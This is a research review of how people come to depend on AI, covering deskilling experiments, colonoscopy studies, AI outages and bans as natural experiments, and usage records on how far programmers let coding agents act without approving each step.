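One way to test whether a shop owner depends on a pricing agent after years of use is to take the agent away and see how well the owner sets prices alone. Researchers have run many tests like this, though mostly with school-type problems. They randomly assign people to two groups, give one group an AI assistant for some tasks, then remove it and compare how both groups do on further tasks without help.

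Taking AI assistance away measures one part of dependence, people's ability to do the work themselves. A firm with very capable human buyers may still be unable to give up its agents if its suppliers no longer answer the phone. These experiments also compare the AI group with a control group, whereas dependence is defined by whether people would be worse off than before they adopted AI. If the control group improved through practice, the AI group can score lower without having got worse.

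A lower score can therefore mean that people did not learn a skill, lost one they had, or still have it but give up sooner. The difference matters to an employer because someone who never learned to price tents needs training, while someone who gives up too easily may only need a reason to keep trying.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. For the last three problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a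 wrong answer affected their pay, so the researchers used the skip rate to measure persistence.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a selection problem. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If the groups were equally able at the start, about 44 people who stayed in the AI group would have been excluded had they been in the control group. If those 44 solved none of the final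 problems, the rest of the AI group averaged 75%, and the difference between the groups disappears.

The second experiment largely fixed this. All 667 participants first solved three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used those problems to decide whom to exclude, which removed similar shares of the two groups (11.7% and 12.9%). They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions its members had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost its AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

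The third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice tests for American college entrance exams. As before, participants took an exclusion test before anyone had AI. Both gaps were clear this time, although the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

Giving up explains only part of the loss. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in problems solved, so about half the loss would remain even if people had solved every extra problem they skipped.

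How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while the 27% who asked for hints solved 76%. But the 12% who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Ignoring the assistant can't have improved their fraction skills, so abler people were probably more likely to ignore it, and weaker ones may have been more likely to ask for answers. The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems, but such a short test is a poor measure of ability.

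Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They did not test this explanation. They tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so the study can't show whether the effect wears off within an hour or lasts for months.

### Not learning a skill

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles, which people get better at quickly. The 124 participants, all university graduates, put six objects in order using five clues. They first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could request help from a simulated AI, which revealed the correct place of one object per request. Each request reduced a participant's bonus by about 1.5 cents in one of these groups and 2.7 cents in the other. Everyone then worked alone again.

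People with the cheaper help asked for it 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 times in the other group. A difference in this direction was expected, but individuals varied so much that it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a significant result one time in ten.

All three groups improved. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with the more expensive help and by 1.32 with the cheaper help. People with the cheaper help therefore gained about a third less than people without AI, though this difference passed only the same lenient test. They ended up as accurate as the other groups but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who never had help.

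People who spent more of their time thinking alone improved more. The number of requests did not predict how much people learned once Wu and colleagues controlled for how long they had worked on each puzzle before asking. Participants chose when to ask, so this result has the same weakness as the comparison of hints and answers. Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A retailer could likewise overestimate a trainee buyer's skill if it judged the trainee by purchases made with an agent.

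Larger and more realistic studies have found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised students' results in mathematics practice by 48%, but those who had used it scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI assistance learned less about an unfamiliar code library. That task is closer to ordinary work, where people often have to learn a tool while using it.

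Not every study finds that people do worse after losing AI assistance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people did no worse after losing the AI, and less educated participants did slightly better than those who had never had it. However, the follow-up came immediately and did not include a new task that used the same skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

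### Losing a skill

Ten minutes with an assistant can't show whether experts lose skills they have used for decades. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

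Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the two groups of patients differed. For example, 62% of patients were women before the change and 55% after. That difference should have raised detection, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The fall in detection also remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. But the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. Zhou adds that 19 doctors are a small sample, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how many adenomas they find.

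The doctors may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Osmani also doubted that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

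Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, mention a further objection, that the fall in adenomas found per colonoscopy was not statistically significant. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the main result, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, so the growths the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

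#### Two larger studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly worse once the AI was removed.

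For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, with a range from 11% to 47%, so a modest loss would fit both studies. The Norwegian trial would also have missed a loss that affected only smaller growths. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

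Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms, makes this less likely. Doctors there also worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline over 2,356 colonoscopies. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the Japanese team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team agreed that readers should interpret its result cautiously.

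Budzyń and colleagues also call their study "hypothesis-generating" in an exchange of letters about it. Overall, the evidence that AI stops people from learning is much stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget.

### Designs that keep people practising

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback could reduce reliance on AI without restricting its use. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with guidance or no help, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

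| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that did not. The feedback groups asked for fewer full answers and solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% in the other two groups. Both differences were only just statistically significant. Part of the difference in scores comes from the low score of the group that received only points. Points led people to use the assistant less but did not improve their scores.

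People who received the feedback scored about as well as those who never had AI, so the feedback at most prevented losses. There may have been little loss to prevent, because people who had AI without feedback did not score significantly worse than the no-AI group.

This differs from what Liu and colleagues found with similar problems. Fewer than 40% of people with AI alone ever asked for a full answer, and Maier and colleagues think that having to ask discouraged them. But participants in the earlier experiments also had to type a request. Advance warning may matter as much. Maier and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would take a test without AI, which gave them a reason to practise, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning.

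Other experiments restrict how the AI helps. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, an AI that guided students instead of answering freely largely removed the harm, though people who want an answer can often get one from another assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found in two studies that people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better without it afterwards, but could not show that thinking for themselves caused the difference.

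All these designs suit people who want to learn. Someone who asks an agent to buy a tent wants the tent, and would probably ignore a note about missing out on practice. An employer has more reason to use these designs, because it may need staff who can take over from an agent.

### From puzzles to purchasing

The people in these experiments were mainly online volunteers, students, programmers and doctors, not professional buyers, pricing staff or traders. The results on giving up apply least well to markets, because a volunteer who earns $2.60 whether or not the answers are right has little reason to struggle with fractions, while a shop owner who gives up on setting prices loses money.

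The results on learning carry over better and may understate the problem. A person who copies an answer still reads the question, but a trainee at a shop whose agent reprices everything overnight may never see a pricing decision. Exposure to AI at work can also last a whole career, far longer than in the experiments. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over several weeks, which suggests that the effects can build up.

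For someone who already knows the job, the important question is how quickly the skill returns. The puzzle experiments were too short to measure this because they ended within minutes of removing the AI, and the rate of relearning in the mathematical model of skill loss is only an assumption. The Norwegian trial is more useful because its doctors worked without AI for months, and its results are fairly reassuring. However, the bowels those doctors examine look much the same from year to year, whereas a company's rivals, suppliers and customers change, so a buyer who returned after three years might still know how to negotiate but not what a fair price was.

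Some skills may also fade faster than others. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Similarly, a trader might remember how to place an order but be slow to notice that an agent was malfunctioning.

An AI can also fail while people are still using it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten specialists read breast scans with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their typical detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They may have been able to find these cancers but looked less carefully because the AI had not marked them. A test that removes the AI would not reveal this problem, because people would know that they had to do the work themselves.

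### Whether an obsolete skill is worth keeping

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one task less can give more attention to others, as people did with calculators and autopilot. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

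Calculators are an encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also note that generative AI may differ from calculators because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

Whether a shop should keep an employee in practice depends partly on how likely it is to lose its agent. Suppose the practice costs $2,000 a year, and losing the agent with nobody able to take over would cost $10,000. If the chance of losing it is 5% a year, the expected loss is $500, and the shop does better to let the skill go. Practice becomes worthwhile when the chance is above 20%. The loss would probably be more than $10,000 if many shops lost the same model at once, because they would all be trying to hire the few people who could still do the job.

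A shop owner may also need pricing skills while the agent is working, to check what it does. Prices are harder to check than a calculator's answer, which anyone can verify by redoing the sum. Participants in Anthropic's staged market did not notice when a weaker model got them worse prices, and an owner who no longer knows what a tent should sell for is even less likely to notice.

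## Outages and bans as natural experiments

Most experiments that take AI away from people use puzzles with little at stake, but outages and bans take it away during real work. Researchers treat these events as natural experiments because a technical fault or a regulator's decision, rather than the user's choice, determines who loses access and when.

### What an outage can reveal

When researchers survey shop owners about how their businesses would cope without their pricing agents, the owners have to guess. During an outage, researchers can see what the owners actually do. Owners also can't prepare for the outage or opt out of it, whereas people who volunteer to give up AI may be the ones who need it least.

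Most outages last only a few hours, though. A shop owner can leave yesterday's prices up for an afternoon, put off repricing until the evening or switch to another company's model. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the shop could manage through a year-long outage. But outages also come without warning, which can make a shop look more dependent than it is, since it might cope well with a month to prepare.

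Outage studies compare a day without AI to a normal day with it, not to the time before people adopted it. Suppose a business owner answered 40 customers a day before getting an agent and 60 a day with it. If the number falls to 40 during an outage, the owner has lost the agent's benefit but is no worse off than before getting it. A fall to 25 would show dependence. Few outage studies can make this comparison, because most lack records from before adoption.

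### ChatGPT outages and share trading

In the best-known early study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) matched stock trading records to the times of ChatGPT outages and found that trading volume fell when ChatGPT went down. Alvin Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest it.

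A 6% fall could mean that 6% of trading stopped, or that 60% of it shrank by a tenth. Investors may also have placed some of the missing trades later in the day.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) studied retail investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for 2,340 American shares. Retail volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Shares also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in their price changes accounted for 11.4% of all movement during outages, compared with 17.0% at the comparison times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% and company-specific volatility by 12.1%.

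This looks like correlated behaviour among people who ask the same chatbot for advice, and it is some of the first evidence from a real market for the herding that financial models predict. The size of the effect on the whole market is uncertain because the 27.5% estimate is based on only 21 outages, while the analysis of company news uses thousands of observations from individual shares.

The two studies also interpret similar results in opposite ways. Both found that during outages, prices swung less and trades moved them less. Cheng and colleagues think the outages removed well-informed trading, and they found that ChatGPT made share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. The study of retail investors concludes that the outages removed shared overreaction. Its evidence is that on normal days, prices fell for some minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered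 over several days, as happens when people oversell. This pattern seemed to disappear during outages, but most of the differences between outages and normal days passed only a lenient statistical test, and prices showed no similar reversal after heavy buying. Both accounts could be partly right, since the effect Cheng and colleagues found was stronger in shares held by institutions that trade often.

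Neither study shows that investors had become unable to trade without ChatGPT. More than nine-tenths of normal volume continued.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Bans last longer than outages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that the service broke privacy law. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023). During the ban, shares of companies with high exposure to ChatGPT did about 9% worse than shares of companies with low exposure. Smaller and younger companies were affected most.

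The 9% fall is far too large to reflect only the loss of ChatGPT for a month. A company with steady profits is worth ten years of profit at a discount rate of 10%, so losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by less than 1%. The exposed shares also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had damaged investors' confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because of uncertainty about privacy rules. If so, the fall reflects investors' fear that the companies would lose access in future more than any harm done in April.

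Exposure also differs from use. The main measure was based on how many of an industry's tasks ChatGPT could perform, so a company could count as highly exposed even if no employee used it. Companies that mentioned AI often in calls with investors also did worse, which is slight evidence that use mattered. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

The ban's effect on financial analysts is closer to a measure of dependence. Analysts based in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies and still had ChatGPT. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, whereas during the American outages this gap narrowed by 2.5%. Losing ChatGPT for a month may leave investors less informed even if losing it for a few hours does not, but one ban in one country is too little evidence to establish this.

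Many users got around the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky in which programmers' output fell at first but recovered within days, while searches for software that hides a user's location rose. Employees on a company network could not always get around the ban this way.

### When one model disappears

In June 2026, a ban removed one model but left close substitutes available. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a United States export control directive forced the company to suspend access for everyone until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout.

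The programmers switched almost immediately. Before the ban, 82% of their proposed code changes named Fable 5, and during it 75% named Opus 4.8. The share of their changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that could be due to chance. The programmers proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the ban. Once Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their changes named it.

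This shows that switching between two models from the same maker, inside the same coding tool, can be easy. It does not show that the programmers could have worked without AI, and three days was hardly long enough to come to depend on Fable 5 in particular. The measure was also insensitive, because projects already accepted more than 90% of these changes and, in a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had approved 95% of the accepted changes themselves.

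### The AIDA registry

Most outage studies cover one or two companies, but *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) covers 30 providers. Its AI Incident and Disruption Archive draws on 8,189 reports from status pages, companies' own explanations, archived web pages and news. Many reports describe the same event. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, filed 35 hourly reports for a single outage. Merging duplicates left 5,868 incidents between January 2025 and October 2026.

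The 30 providers include cloud companies and programming platforms as well as AI companies. For the main analysis, Wu selected 709 outages at 17 companies that make AI models. Each outage affected tools that programmers use and lasted between one hour and a day. During about a seventh of the hours in the period, at least one of the 17 companies was having such an outage.

Wu then matched the outages to trading on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Traders there run programs, called bots, that look for quick profits. Some bots do arbitrage, buying a currency where its price is low and selling it where its price is high. Others spot a customer's pending order, buy just before it and sell just after. Anyone can see when an account releases a new bot and when the bot trades, so Wu could tell whether an outage stops people from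 building bots, stops the bots from trading, or both. Wu repeated the analysis on Base, a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum.

| What happened during or after an outage | Level compared with normal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum: accounts releasing a new trading program, day of an eight-hour outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Ethereum: the same, two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
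| Ethereum: the same, three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Ethereum: arbitrage trades, outage at any of the 17 companies | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Base: new programs that traders released directly, OpenAI outage | 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.99 |
| Base: new trading programs, outage at any of the 17 companies | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.09 |
| Base: arbitrage trades, outage at any of the 17 companies | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.02 |

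On Ethereum, an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic cut the number of accounts releasing a trading program by a third, while bots already running traded as usual. Releases of other kinds of program by the same traders fell only to 94% of normal, so a general network fault is unlikely to explain the drop. Controlling for outages at cloud companies did not change the result.

Some of the missing work may only have been late. The estimates for the first three days add up to a shortfall of 0.85 of a normal day's releases, and the rebound on the next day makes up 0.23 of that, or about a quarter. The rebound could be chance. The rest of the programs may have appeared later, but the analysis stops at that point.

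The evidence from Base is weaker than the figure of 0.76 makes it look. That figure includes programs unrelated to trading, and those hardly fell on Ethereum. New trading programs on Base stayed at their normal level during outages when all the companies are taken together, though the number of traders releasing one fell to 0.88 two days after a long outage at OpenAI or Anthropic. The range for the 0.76 also nearly reaches 1, and a study that tests so many combinations of network, company and delay will produce a few such results by chance.

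Liquidations did fall during outages, to between a quarter and a half of their normal level, depending on the sample. In these trades, a bot repays a borrower's loan when the collateral has lost too much value, and takes the collateral at a discount. Liquidations can happen only after prices drop, so the outages may have coincided with quiet periods. In some comparisons, liquidations were already low before the outage began. Wu does not explain the shortfall.

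The blockchain does not record who uses AI to write code, so Wu infers it from the timing. Between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the number of accounts doing arbitrage on Ethereum rose from 914 to 3,749, as one would expect if AI had made bots easier to write. Yet across all strategies, the 50 busiest accounts made about two-thirds of the trades and released under 2% of the new programs. The traders who seem to need AI most account for a small part of the market, so the market could go a week without their new programs and change little.

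### Building with AI and running on it

The bots kept trading because they don't use a language model while they trade. Ethereum processes a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful bot reacts within milliseconds. A language model needs several seconds to answer, so it can help write such a bot but is too slow to run it. Wu's result is therefore weak evidence about agents that consult a model at every step, as shopping agents do.

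A camping retailer could have an AI model choose each price, or have it write an ordinary program that sets prices by fixed rules. If the model goes offline for a day, a retailer that relies on it for each price has nothing to set its prices, while one that uses the program can carry on as before.

The second shop would also be in trouble after a year without AI. Its wholesaler would change the format of its price list, or a new rival would open, and someone would have to update the program. If AI wrote the program and nobody on the staff understands it, the shop depends on AI just as much as the first one does, but takes longer to find out. A short outage is a fair test of whether a business needs AI to run its systems, but it can easily miss that the business needs AI to maintain them.

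People may keep some of the benefits of AI after it goes offline. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This is nearly the opposite of deskilling, though an agent that does the whole job gives its owner much less to learn from.

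A shop that runs on AI can protect itself against short outages by preparing fixed rules that only need to work well enough for an afternoon, such as keeping the last price and never selling a tent for less than $150.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at once. During the outage, Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but losing all three together is unusual. The times below are Pacific time.

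| Service | How long the problems lasted | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error, for the first period |
| Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |

The details come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026); ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, which gives the start of Claude's problems; and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, which reports that the last outage ended at 10:07 a.m. All three services had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. The faults also affected the connections that other companies' software uses to reach Claude and Grok, so agents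 built on those models could have failed too.

When Xinhua reported on the failures the next day, nobody had established a common cause. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*), so at least one other organisation was relying on the Memphis centre. A shared cause is therefore plausible for some of the failures, but OpenAI's routing error may have been a coincidence. The number of services affected is also uncertain. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Google's Gemini, whose users had complained of failures, but eWeek wrote that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

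The reports describe thousands of people losing access and businesses facing disruption, but none measures lost sales or output. A single morning would be a poor basis for measuring either, because Wu needed hundreds of outages to detect a fall in new trading programs.

### Whether a second supplier helps

Cheng told Alvin Lee that the failure of one AI tool would not shut down the stock market, because large financial institutions use several. The archive's figures partly support this. Over 22 months, or about 16,000 hours, it lists 887 hours of developer outages at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic. If the two companies' failures were independent, both would have had outages at the same time for only about 47 hours, and a business that could switch instantly between them would have avoided most of the disruption.

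But failures sometimes share a cause. Among outages of this kind for which companies gave a cause, the most common was a fault at a cloud provider they relied on, which accounted for 27%. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and other OpenAI services had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier, whose automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. A shop that buys from two AI companies is no safer against such a fault if both rent computers from the same supplier, and it may be unable to find out whether they do.

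The backup can also be overwhelmed. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all went down on the same day. According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), Perplexity had run out of capacity after a surge in requests. Some of those requests may have come from people who could not reach the other two, though the report does not show this. The same could happen with shopping agents. Muse accounts for 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, and Grok for 19%. If Muse failed and half of its orders moved to Grok, Grok's load would rise to about 2.4 times its normal level within minutes.

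A second supplier therefore protects a business well when the first has a fault of its own, but poorly when the cause affects both suppliers or everyone switches at once. The business also needs a contract with the second supplier in advance, and has to test that its own instructions and tools work with that supplier's model. Employees who could take over by hand would help in either case, if the business still has any.

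### Four days without language models

Outage data show that people did less, but not what they did instead or how they felt about it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without language models for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

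Several participants put work off, including one who saved up tasks to start after the study ended. Others did lower-quality work, for example by sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Participants found searching the web laborious and had not realised how much longer their tasks would take. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some participants were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to burden them.

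Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt that the results were their own. They had time for fewer tasks, so they had to decide which ones mattered. Some realised that they had been handing over the core of their profession to the AI. A few asked other people for help and found them more useful than the AI.

The study can't show how common these experiences are, because Oh and colleagues chose people who already relied heavily on language models. They also did not measure how much the participants produced. The participants knew that the models would be back in four days, so they could easily postpone tasks. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a programming assignment that week, so the study probably missed some of the people who would have struggled most.

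All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues nevertheless argue that the difficulties arose mostly because people had arranged their work around instant help, much as they arrange it around electricity, and not because they had lost ability. If so, going back would be easier, because rearranging a working day is easier than relearning a profession. But this explanation fits some participants less well, such as the software developer who admitted to being unable to find a bug.

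Participants also felt they had little choice about using language models. One engineering student used to consider it cheating, but now believed that "you're the only one losing out if you don't". The same student thought people would have started talking to each other more if the study had lasted a year. Both remarks fit lock-in, though it is less clear whether the participants would want everyone to stop using the models. They valued what they had regained, but one compared working without AI to living without a dishwasher.

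## Usage records, surveys and attempts to withdraw

AI companies' usage records show how much people hand over to AI when no outage or short study interrupts their use. A few organisations have tried to take back some of what they handed over.

### Delegation and experience

The most detailed public records concern programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. With full auto-approve, the agent acts without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 used it in more than 40%.

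Growing trust is only one possible reason for the rise. New users start with manual approval and may take a while to change the setting. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. (A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.) Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks that need more correction.

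Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and Anthropic could see no human involvement in the other 27%. The true figure for actions without human involvement could be higher than 27%, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, or lower, because customers may check results later in their own systems. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). The sample doesn't show whether human involvement has changed over time.

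Almost half of these actions were software engineering, while sales, finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few percent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a shop owner has no such test for a price, so trust in a pricing agent could grow more slowly or rest on less evidence. Some agents in the sample traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

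### When approval becomes a habit

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too. But when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They seem to have kept judging what the agent should do while approving the individual steps with little scrutiny.

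Many had also stopped seeing some of the requests. In June, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and almost all of them had one broad enough to permit practically anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, which could not continue for more than a year. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

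Anthropic then changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. From 14 August, a separate program checked each action and blocked the risky ones, unless the user had chosen another setting. The user goes back to approving actions by hand only if the program blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic argues that this is safer than having people click through requests, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. It also has a commercial interest in the new default, since it reports that business users in this mode complete about 25% more code changes.

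Users had been giving up step-by-step review gradually and at different speeds. The new default changed the practice of a large group within weeks, much as an update to a model changes all its copies. The owner of a pricing agent could follow the same path, first approving every price, then allowing any change below 10%, and eventually leaving the checking to the supplier's software.

This evidence doesn't measure dependence directly. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is a lot of coding practice to give up, but someone who approves every action may still be able to write the code. The records are consistent with the skill-loss model's claim that people delegate more over time, but they don't test its claim that people's skills decline.

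### What firms say about their staff and suppliers

A firm's ability to take work back from an agent depends partly on whether it still employs people who can do it. In a September 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 1% of service firms in its region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 1,163 senior leaders, also in 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisations had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

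Orgvue surveyed leaders of medium-sized and large organisations and, unlike the New York survey, did not limit its question to six months. It also has a product to sell to firms that plan their workforce badly, so the New York figure deserves more weight. But layoffs are a poor measure of whether a firm has lost the people who could take over from its AI agents, because a retailer can lose its last experienced buyer by not replacing someone who retires.

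Having several suppliers is a different kind of protection. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But five models can come from just two companies, and a firm that uses five may never have tried working without AI. It would be more useful to ask when staff last did the job without AI and how long it took them.

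Some large organisations may not know how much they rely on one supplier. When the US Defense Department decided to stop using Claude, it had to order its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products.

### The Defense Department leaves Claude

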